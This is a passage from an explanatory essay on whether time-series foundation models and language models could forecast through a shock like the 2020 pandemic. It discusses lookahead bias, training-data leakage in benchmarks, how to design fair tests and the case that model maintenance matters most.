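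Moirai's lead in 2020–2022 is also suspiciously large. Growth figures up to March 2020 contain no sign of a lockdown, so a model that uses only those figures should miss the next quarter's fall. Part of the later rebound was predictable, because growth measured against a collapsed quarter a year earlier is bound to be high. Another possible explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the models' training data included the New Zealand figures.

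*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested forecasts of how much the prices of 50 assets would fluctuate and compared the results before and after 1 March 2020. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and nearly all the foundation models that did worse than a simple statistical model over the whole sample also did worse in both periods.

In tests on electricity demand, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, found that Chronos-2, a foundation model from Amazon, gave the best forecasts when it had accurate information about future conditions. Its accuracy fell as that information became noisier, and TimesNet, a network trained only on the local data, held up better. This weakness could matter in the first days of a lockdown, when forecasts of how many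 people will go to work are very noisy.

### Why tests on 2020 flatter newer models

A language model trained on text up to 2024 has almost certainly processed reports that air traffic collapsed in April 2020. If a researcher gives it airline data up to February 2020 and asks for a forecast for April, a good answer may come from those reports rather than from the data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a company whose shares rose about 318% the day after it received an American government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. If a model rates the announcement as good news for the shares, the rating may come from reports of that rise, and hiding names and dates removes only some of the cues that identify the event.

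*DatedGPT* (2026) measured the effect of hindsight by comparing versions of the same language model. One rated each year's company headlines using only text from before that year, and another rated all of them after training on text up to 2024. For one family of models, the extra information in the later version's ratings had a coefficient of 40.1 basis points (about 0.4 percentage points of share return), which no investor could have earned at the time. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that language models can't reliably tell what date their knowledge comes from, and uses a separate program to check each claim in a forecast.

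Forecasting models trained on numbers have the same problem. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Meyer and colleagues that, of 401 datasets used to test 22 foundation models, only about 6% were absent from every model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points. Removing the tested series from the training data may not be enough, because a model trained on thousands of other series from 2020 could learn that a steep drop that March usually reverses by summer, and would then score well on a series it had never encountered.

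A model trained on 2020 data might handle another lockdown better than its predecessors did. But the test can't show how it would handle a shock unlike anything in its training data, as COVID-19 was for the models of 2020.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test on 2020 needs a model trained only on text from before the pandemic. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists ChronoGPT, a family of 26 language models, each trained on text up to 31 December of a different year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT, with 12 such models from 2013 onward. Researchers could give the 2019 versions the news of early 2020 day by day. But these models have at most 1.55 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, so a poor result wouldn't show how a larger system would do.

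The news has to come from an archive, because search engines reveal later knowledge even with a date filter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to dates before 6 January 2021 that still returned an article on how the American Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of what happened that day.

Economic data can also leak later information into a test, because statistical agencies revise early estimates of economic growth by more than a percentage point on average. A model that uses the revised figures has information no forecaster had at the time. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, built a small forecaster that avoids both kinds of leak. They trained it on about ten million simulated series, some with sudden steps and spikes. For each month, they then fitted standard economic models to the figures as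 published at that time, simulated new series from those models, and spent nine minutes adapting the forecaster to the new series. One month ahead, it beat a simple benchmark for 86% of 123 American economic series, and its error on employment was 25% lower.

Yet Carriero and colleagues left out every forecast for January to June 2020 so that the disruption wouldn't distort the comparison. That is reasonable for ranking models in ordinary times, but those months matter most here. Their paper does cite a study in which Chronos-2's advantage over a standard economic model was largest in crises. But Chronos-2 is a pretrained model, and tests of such models may suffer from leaks, so that result needs the same caution as Moirai's.

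The score should also reward fast recovery. *Position* (2026), an argument against universal forecasting models, proposes counting how many observations a model needs after a break before its error returns to normal. A model that is wrong for three days and one that is wrong for three months could have similar average errors over an otherwise calm year. The test should compare each system with a specialised model that its owners keep updating, since almost any system would beat a model that is no longer updated.

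Tests on events that haven't happened yet avoid hindsight. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests language models on economic figures before their official release. But a live test includes a sudden break only if one happens to occur. *Foundation or Formula?* uses simulated series, which can include a break whenever the designer wants one, but only of a kind the designer has thought of. None of the tests described above measured how a leading general-purpose system performs, without hindsight, in the first weeks of a shock on the scale of 2020.

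### The maintenance view

Another possible reading is that the failures of 2020 came mainly from poor maintenance and poor methods. Michigan's sepsis model was weak before the pandemic, most of the new COVID-19 models had faults that a statistician could have identified in advance, and French forecasters removed about half of their extra error within a month by updating their models. On this view, the type of model matters less than whether anyone checks and repairs it. The Maduro episode fits this view, since the information was available and the product did not look it up. Current testing fits too, because developers who test a model on its own training data repeat a fault that reviewers found in COVID-19 imaging studies.

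This view explains much of the record, but not all. Even with methods chosen in hindsight, the French forecasters could remove only half of their extra error in that first month. Maintaining a model can't provide data about a sudden change on its first day.

General-purpose models may also be harder for their users to repair. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) notes that an electricity model made of separate parts lets an operator correct the weekly pattern during a lockdown without changing the effect of temperature. A large pretrained network has no such part to adjust. Retraining it on a short record can also make it less accurate, as happened with Chronos-2 on most economic series in work that Carriero and colleagues cite. *SWIFT* (2026) points out that methods for adapting a model during use must wait for new observations, as the French filters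 did.

A company that rents a language model has even less access to it, because the vendor holds the weights, as Epic did for Michigan's sepsis alerts. Unlike Michigan, the company can change the model's written instructions within hours, but it would still need its own records of past forecasts and outcomes to find out whether the new instructions had helped.
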